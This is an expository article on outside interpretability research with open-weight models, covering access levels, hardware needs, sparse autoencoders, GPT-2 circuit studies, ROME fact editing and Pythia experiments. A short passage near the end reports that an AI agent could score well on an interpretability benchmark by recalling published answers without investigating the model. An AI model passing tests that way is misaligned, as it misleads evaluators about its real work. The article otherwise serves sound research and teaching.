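# Open-weight models and released sparse autoencoders in outside interpretability research

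## What it takes to study a language model from the inside

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Today it mainly studies large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This research requires a model's weights, the billions of trained numbers that determine how it responds, which chatbot users never receive. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, so these models are called closed. Other developers, including Meta with Llama, Google with Gemma and Alibaba with Qwen, publish weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models let academics, independent researchers, nonprofits and startups do work that only the developer could otherwise do. Since 2024 these outside researchers have also relied on sparse autoencoders that others trained and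 released. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal numbers in terms of units that people can read more easily.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Most interpretability work uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021). An embedding step turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention consists of several heads that move information between tokens. For example, in "the cat slept because it was tired", a head can carry information about "cat" to the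 position of "it". The MLP works on one token at a time. It computes the values of a few thousand neurons from the vector, passes them through a nonlinear function and converts the result back to the vector's size. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Each part of a layer reads the vector it receives through a linear map and adds its own output to that vector. The running vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running vector is called the residual stream, and it is the only channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in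 earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. The results of a great deal of computation therefore have to share relatively few dimensions.

Researchers call the vector at a given layer, for a given token, an activation. Activations are the raw data of the field.

### Levels of access

Companies sell access to their models through an API, an interface that other programs can use. The user sends text and gets text back, sometimes with the probability of the output, and *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes this as the usual access to the most powerful models. Researchers can learn much about a model's behaviour this way, but nothing directly about what causes it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that, even for behaviour, sampling cannot cover every possible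 input and has proved unreliable at finding backdoors. They add that companies are reluctant to offer more access partly because outsiders can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities alone.

With downloaded weights, researchers can experiment on a model's internal computation. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) observe in *NNsight and NDIF* that research on internals follows one pattern: the experimenter inserts code between the network's computational steps. The code may record activations, or overwrite them and let the computation continue. In one of their demonstrations, on Llama 3.1 8B, three lines of code set three neurons in one MLP layer to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the", and the continuation flips in meaning, for instance to "lie". An intervention like this provides evidence of causation, which recording activations cannot.

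One backward pass can compute gradients that estimate how much a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would change the output, which takes less compute than testing each change separately. The researcher can also change the weights themselves, by editing them or by fine-tuning (further training on chosen data). A downloaded model doesn't change, so anyone can repeat the experiment years later on identical weights, whereas a company may withdraw or update the model behind an API.

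A model's weights alone don't show how it developed during training or what text it was trained on. To study that, a researcher needs the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a framework for investigating AI systems after an incident, includes both in its fullest level of access, along with the training pipeline. According to the framework, they allow an investigator to trace an output to training examples and compare weights between versions. A researcher who finds an interesting attention head in the finished model can run the same test on every checkpoint to find when the head appeared, then look up the data used at that point in training. In the framework, the investigator with this level of access is typically the model's owner. A few developers give outside researchers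 nearly the same access by releasing the weights, data, code and checkpoints together.

Intermediate arrangements have been proposed and are occasionally used. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run arbitrary processes on a model without copying its parameters. This is technically possible for closed models, but the developer decides whether to allow it.

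### How much memory a model needs

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with the necessary hardware can use them. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, so they take up 2 gigabytes for every billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 2 bytes each | Hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 0.25 GB | any laptop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | one high-end gaming card |
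| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | two 80 GB data-centre GPUs |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | sixteen 80 GB GPUs in two machines, or eight 141 GB GPUs in one |

These figures are minimums, because a running model also has to store intermediate results for the text it is processing. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, NVIDIA gives 16 GB as the minimum but recommends 33 GB, slightly more than the 32 GB on its *GeForce RTX 5090*, a consumer card. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) adds the cache that attention keeps of earlier tokens to the 140 GB needed for the weights. The H200, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA lists at 141 GB, would hold the weights but leave only 1 GB for that cache and other intermediate results.

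Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues judge that laboratories with 80 GB cards can work with models up to about this size. Larger models are much harder to work with. The 253-billion-parameter model in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) still fits on one machine with eight such cards, with about 62 GB of weights on each. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model does not fit, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran it at this precision across 16 GPUs in two machines. An outside researcher who does the same must write experiment code that works with a network split across different cards.

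Rounding the weights to fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs. At 4 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model takes 35 GB. vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, recommends 8 bits for serving the 405-billion-parameter Llama from a single machine, with little loss of accuracy. That loss is easy to accept in an application, but interpretability researchers have more reason to hesitate because rounding changes the numbers they study. Fine-tuning increases memory use, since storing a gradient for every parameter at the same precision takes as much additional memory as the weights.

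### Why single neurons looked hard to read

Once the model fits in memory and its activations are saved to disk, a researcher can pick a neuron, collect the passages on which its value is highest, and look for a common theme, but often there isn't one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For several years most of the field considered them typical of language models, a view that came under dispute in 2026.

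The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as "this is Korean". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this happens in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, and they interfered somewhat with one another.

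Superposition is useful only when features are rarely active together. Suppose five features are represented by directions spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each show a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero leaves only the true feature, though it now reads 0.69. But if two features are active at strength 1 with an inactive one between them, the inactive one reads 0.62 and the active ones 0.19 each, so no threshold can remove the false reading and keep the true ones. A space of thousands of dimensions has far more room for nearly perpendicular directions, so a few dozen features can be active together without this failure.

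If the hypothesis is right, a neuron looks muddled because it is the wrong unit to study: it is one axis of a space whose meaningful directions don't line up with individual neurons. Researchers then have to find those directions without knowing in advance what they are.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this by learning to copy activations through a bottleneck. Its encoder takes an activation x, a vector of n numbers, and computes a much longer vector of M numbers:

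f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix, b_enc a vector of constants, and σ a function that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from whatever is left:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and the decoder adds these directions up in the proportions that f(x) gives. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call the learned units latents, to keep them apart from the features that the model is supposed to have. The distinction is worth holding on to, because whether latents match features is the point at issue. All the latents together form a dictionary, and their number M is its width. Training minimises

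‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

over billions of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, and S is a penalty on using many latents, with λ setting its weight. Without some restriction the exercise would be pointless, since an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy every activation perfectly and learn nothing. Sparsity is also what makes the problem solvable. Many combinations of M directions add up to the same n numbers, but few of them use only a handful of directions.

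A toy example with two dimensions and three latents shows how the choice of σ matters. The latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder measures the activation along the same directions, and all constants are zero. The activation (3, 4) is five times the third direction, so the ideal latent values are 0, 0 and 5. Because the directions overlap, the encoder's raw values are 3, 4 and 5.

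The earliest SAEs on language models used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. All three raw values here are positive, so ReLU keeps them and the decoder returns (6, 8) instead of (3, 4). Lowering every raw value by 4 sets the two false readings to zero, but it also reduces the true one from 5 to 1, and the reconstruction falls to (0.6, 0.8). In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a similar picture to argue that ReLU forces a choice between false positives and underestimates.

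The L1 penalty usually used with ReLU makes the underestimates worse. It is the sum of the latents' values, so it penalises how large the latents are as well as how many are active. For a single latent of true strength a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, which is always too low. Halving every latent and doubling every decoder direction also reduces the penalty without changing the output. Trainers commonly prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1.

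TopK keeps the k largest values and discards the others. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. With k = 1, the toy SAE keeps the 5 and returns (3, 4) exactly. TopK needs no penalty, and the experimenter sets the sparsity directly. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term.

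JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged, so a threshold of 4.5 also yields 0, 0, 5. The penalty counts active latents regardless of their size. The thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly has no effect on most examples, so ordinary gradient descent gets no signal. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from values that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity, and often slightly better.

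An SAE's width can overstate how many of its latents are in use. Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents went dead during training, meaning they stopped activating altogether. Training a single SAE takes a modest amount of compute. Each one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took about twelve hours on one GPU. A suite for every layer of several models takes far more, and Gemma Scope used over a fifth of the compute that trained GPT-3. The same methods can also train transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output instead of its input.

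### How to tell whether an SAE is any good

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In the toy case it is 3 for the plain ReLU and 1 for TopK. A low L0 means there are few active latents to read per token, but it doesn't measure whether those latents mean anything.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction accuracy. It is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than that guess. FVU treats errors of equal size alike, regardless of how the model uses the missing information. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar FVU for SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs, but replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions did consistently more damage in the residual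 stream. They suspect that small errors there are harmful because every later layer takes the stream as input.

Delta loss measures that damage. The researcher replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the model runs and records how much its prediction error rises. This is the most informative of the three numbers, but it is an average over ordinary text, so an SAE could lose everything the model knows about a rare subject with little effect on the score. Interpreting the result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's largest SAE on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, on a scale where zero corresponds to deleting the activations. Gao and colleagues distrusted that scale because deletion does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10%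 of GPT-4's compute.

An SAE could even score perfectly on all three and still be useless. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary with a latent for every possible activation. Only one latent is active at a time and reconstruction is exact, but the dictionary contains no structure.

Real SAEs are less degenerate than that, but they can also score well while missing most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions far more frequent than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, but the other three, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent.

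Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored almost as well, with 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept. But the most successful variant was not fully random. Each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at least 0.8, and in a large space that lets it reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to the start. Such an SAE may have learned a good deal, so the result is stronger evidence against the tests than against the SAEs.

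*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs, and reached a similar conclusion about the tests by a different method. Scores on two of its six quality metrics could get worse the longer an SAE trained. The best of the other metrics distinguished very different designs well enough, but were less reliable for variants of the same design. When Chanin trained four such variants three times each, changing only the random seed, a different variant came first each time on nine of the 34 scores.

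## GPT-2 as the common test model, 2019 to 2022

Researchers developed many of the methods for studying language models from the inside before anyone trained a large sparse autoencoder, and they did much of that work on GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million parameters. It held back the larger versions out of concern that people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The 355-million-parameter version came out in May and the 774-million one in August. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters and now usually called GPT-2 XL, followed in November.

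OpenAI used the months in between to look for misuse and found little. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* also reported that the company had talked to more than five groups that had already replicated the model, so holding back the weights could only delay access. The *GPT-2 1.5B release* included code and weights, but OpenAI never published the training data. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI offered it only through an API. Anyone outside the company who wanted to study the internals of a GPT model had to use GPT-2 or an imitation of it.

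### Why researchers chose the smallest version

GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. That makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs, few enough to test one at a time. The model fits on a laptop or any GPU, so a researcher can run thousands of these tests with little compute. Its architecture is also simpler than that of many later models, which use gated MLPs or split layers into experts.

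Software made GPT-2 an even easier choice. After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, Neel Nanda found plenty of open-source tools for running and training models but very few for studying their internals. In 2022 Nanda created TransformerLens to fill this gap, modelling the library on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. Users can record, edit or replace any activation while the model runs. One implementation covers many GPT-style models, so code written for GPT-2 also works on the others once the user changes the model name. Nanda argued that a small model in a Colab notebook, which runs in a web browser on Google's machines, was enough for many important open problems.

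### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist described one of the first widely used techniques, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies GPT-2's unembedding step to the activations of earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there, to get scores for the next token, known as logits. Because the residual stream is a running sum, its value partway through the model might already resemble the final one. In GPT-2, the resulting guesses made intuitive sense and took very little computation.

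The logit lens did not carry over well to other open-weight models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to produce plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the logit lens seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently, and the unembedding step is suited only to the last layer's representation.

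### Induction heads in Anthropic's private models

Meanwhile, Anthropic was studying models that nobody else could download. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) analysed 34 transformers that the company had trained, the largest with 13 billion parameters. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared earlier in a text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to the token that followed "Mrs" last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token. The induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head then searches for a position whose previous token matches the current one.

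Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models normally can't form them, and their in-context learning never improved much. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the improvement too.

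"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) reports experiments that deleted attention heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. The paper reports no such tests for the full-scale models, where the computation needed to delete every head in turn grows faster than the model does. Its evidence on large models is therefore mainly correlational, as the paper acknowledges.

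The paper ends with comments from outside researchers invited by Anthropic. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the definition to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, such as head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL. Adam Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, studied two-layer models. They replaced the earlier head's attention with a pattern that always looks one token back, and recovered 99% of the accuracy lost by deleting the head. Replacing the induction head's attention with a simple matching rule recovered about 65%.

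These replies confirmed that the heads exist outside Anthropic's models and work roughly as described. But the main claim was about training, and nobody outside Anthropic could test it on the 13-billion-parameter model because Anthropic had not released the checkpoints. Researchers could not use GPT-2 instead, since OpenAI had released only the final weights.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

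The best-known result on GPT-2 explains how its smallest version completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, looked for the circuit for this task, meaning the subset of the model's components that performs it. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

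Their main tool was path patching. The simpler activation patching runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's output from the second run into the first, and lets everything downstream respond. If the answer changes, the component matters, but it may act on the output directly or through any number of later heads. Path patching isolates a single route:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, which has no right answer.
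2. Rerun the original with one head's output taken from the three-name version and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what the chosen receiver, such as a later head or the final output, would now get as input.
3. Run the original once more, changing only that receiver's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

A large drop means that the route carries information the model needs. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards.

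Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which the researchers called name mover heads, directly raised the score of the right name. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero.) They attended strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers fed single names through each head's output matrix. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

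The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer them away from "John". Wang and colleagues found these four heads by patching the name movers' inputs. The four heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and pass on a signal with two parts, the name itself and the position where it first appeared. The researchers inverted or scrambled each part separately and found that the logit difference was roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for an inverted one. Position therefore mattered more than twice as much as the name. With both inverted, the model preferred "John" by 3.16.

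The position signal came from heads that detect the repetition at the second "John". Some attend directly to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John" with the help of heads that attend to the previous token. Here the induction heads' output indicates the position of the first "John", whereas Olsson and colleagues had described them as copying tokens.

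| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by pattern matching |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
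| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are removed |

When the researchers removed all three name movers, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. They guessed that the negative heads might hedge against confident mistakes.

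#### How well the circuit passed its tests

Wang and colleagues tested the 26 heads in three ways. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over sentences with three names, built from the same template. This deletes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar.

Faithfulness measures whether the circuit can do the task alone. With all other heads removed, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of full performance. This test is weak by itself, because a reduced circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer, within 0.1.

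A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. If a model contains two mechanisms that can each do the job, a description of only one would be faithful but incomplete. To test for completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers chose heads at random or removed a whole class at once. The 13-head circuit failed the whole-class test. But when an algorithm searched for the most damaging combinations of heads, the gap between the circuit and the full model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These combinations usually mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could explain them.

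Minimality means that every head is needed. For each head, the researchers found a setting in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full value. This threshold is low, and some heads barely contributed.

The circuit also suggested a way to cause errors. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should make it fail more often. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made GPT-2 small rank the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model fails at the task when all MLPs after the first layer are removed.

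### A circuit for comparing years

The indirect-object study gave little attention to MLPs, but a second circuit in GPT-2 small depends on them. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. They scored the model by adding up the probabilities of all later years and subtracting those of the rest. GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%.

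Path patching used copies of the sentences in which the start year ended in 01, so that almost any continuation was valid. A few attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carried the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 did the comparison. The logit lens showed that the heads' outputs pointed to the start year, while the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raised the scores of exactly the years after it.

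When only the circuit received the true start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the original. Swapping the two inputs gave a score of −36.6%, which is strong evidence that the circuit is necessary. The indirect-object study had no direct equivalent of this second test.

### Doubts about the circuits

Because the weights were public, other researchers could rerun the tests under different conditions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had removed components in the same way. When they applied these different methods to existing circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, the faithfulness scores often changed significantly.

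One reason is that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by removing whole heads, so connections outside the circuit could still carry information between heads inside it. The value that replaces a removed head's output also matters. An average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, whereas setting the output to zero removes it and makes the circuit's task harder. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. The 87% is therefore the result of one particular test, and I would not read it as the share of the behaviour that the circuit explains.

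The size of a circuit also depends on the faithfulness threshold the researcher chooses. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a standard model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on the indirect-object task, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. A version trained to resist adversarial inputs looked equally simple at 85%, but needed only 2,000 connections to reach 95%.

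### Locating and editing facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Other researchers studied where a model stores factual knowledge, which required larger models that store more facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is unmodified and predicts "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which spoils the prediction. The third keeps the noise but restores a single activation from the first run, and the researchers measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" this recovers.

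Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability GPT-2 XL assigned to the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the original activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

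They tested this by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP as a table that returns a value for each key. The key k is the vector of neuron values at the end of the subject's name. An optimiser finds a value v that makes the model answer, say, "Paris", and the edit is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other entries.

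On a test set of false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of their paraphrases. It still gave the true answer a higher probability for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also scored 100% on the edited prompts, but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

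The edits worked, but they were poor evidence of where the facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects. Editing worked well at an early-to-middle layer wherever tracing located the fact.

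### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons

In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, its older and much weaker model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 passages of text along with a neuron's activations and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real values.

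Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's post on the work, most of the neurons with these scores weren't very interesting, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's, though also imperfect. Even a high score shows only that a neuron's activity correlates with the input. A neuron active on full stops might prepare the model for a capital letter or help it count sentences, and the method can't tell which.

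GPT-4 was available only through the API, but OpenAI released the explanations, scores and code, so outsiders could compare every explanation with the neuron it described. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron was active on all the text that matched its explanation and on no other text, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how GPT-2 handled the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little causal effect on how GPT-2 handled the concept.

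### GPT-2 in current research

Researchers later used GPT-2 small in early work on sparse autoencoders, and they still use it. TransformerLens now supports more than 9,000 models, but the first example in its documentation still loads GPT-2. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the indirect-object task to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, about one in five in the paper's version of the test. One reason for choosing the task was that the findings could be compared with the published circuit.

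Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do interpretability work. Rediscovering that published circuit is an obvious exercise, but an agent may already know the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small and refers to the published literature for their locations, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and lists only one of the two main induction heads. An agent that knows this much could score highly without investigating the model.

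## Pythia and Llama, 2023

GPT-2 was convenient to experiment on, but OpenAI had released only its final weights, and by 2023 even the largest version was weak. In 2023, EleutherAI, the nonprofit that built GPT-J, released Pythia, a model family designed for research, along with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Meta's LLaMA, released the same year, was far more capable than GPT-2, but Meta shared only the final weights, and at first only with researchers it approved.

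### Pythia's design

Pythia has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Each of the 16 models was trained on about 300 billion tokens, in batches of 2 million. For each version of the Pile, all eight sizes were trained on the same text in the same order.

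EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model: the random starting weights, ten from the first 512 training steps, and one for every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compares this with the fewest checkpoints available for any model size in each earlier suite. GPT-Neo came closest with 30, and BLOOM had eight. EleutherAI also released a tool that reconstructs the exact batch of text used at any training step.

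| Design choice | What researchers can test |
|---|---|
| Eight sizes with the same recipe | Whether a circuit or a bias changes with size |
| 154 checkpoints per model | When a component forms, and whether it lasts |
| Same text in the same order | Whether a difference between sizes remains when the text is identical |
| Versions with and without duplicates | Whether repeated documents affect what a model learns |
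| Public data and training code | What happens if part of training uses different text |

EleutherAI put consistency between models ahead of performance. For example, every Pythia model computes attention and the MLP in parallel, although earlier work had advised against this for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. The models still performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size. EleutherAI also retrained the whole suite because batch sizes and learning-rate schedules had differed between some models in the first version. Retraining doubled the total computation to 544,280 GPU-hours.

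### Three experiments on training data

Biderman and colleagues used the suite for three experiments that no earlier suite would have allowed. In the first, they repeated the last 7% of training, or 21 billion tokens, from a saved checkpoint. They kept the text and its order the same but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this at four model sizes, and for the 1.4-billion-parameter model they also repeated the last 21%. They then tested which pronouns, such as "him" or "her", the models chose for people in stereotyped occupations. Every retrained model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than before, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. Accuracy on a general language test hardly fell.

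Only the pronouns differed, so they very likely caused the drop in bias. The size of the drop is less certain. Bias also fell on a second benchmark, but the scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the model or the benchmark caused the fluctuation. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small Pythia models from different random seeds. They found large variation in bias scores and suspect that the benchmarks are unreliable.

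The second experiment tested whether models memorise text better if they read it late in training, as several of the researchers had expected. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of the about 146 million training sequences and counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, memorised sequences appeared at a steady rate throughout training, closely following a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events with a constant average rate. A developer therefore can't prevent memorisation by moving sensitive text earlier in training. Biderman and colleagues suggest placing such text at the start anyway, because the developer can then notice memorisation before training finishes.

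The third experiment tested whether models do better on terms that appear more often in their training data. The researchers posed multiplication problems such as "What is 12 times 7?" and counted how often the first number had appeared in that data by each checkpoint. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of numbers and the least common tenth, with four worked examples in the prompt.

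| Training step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

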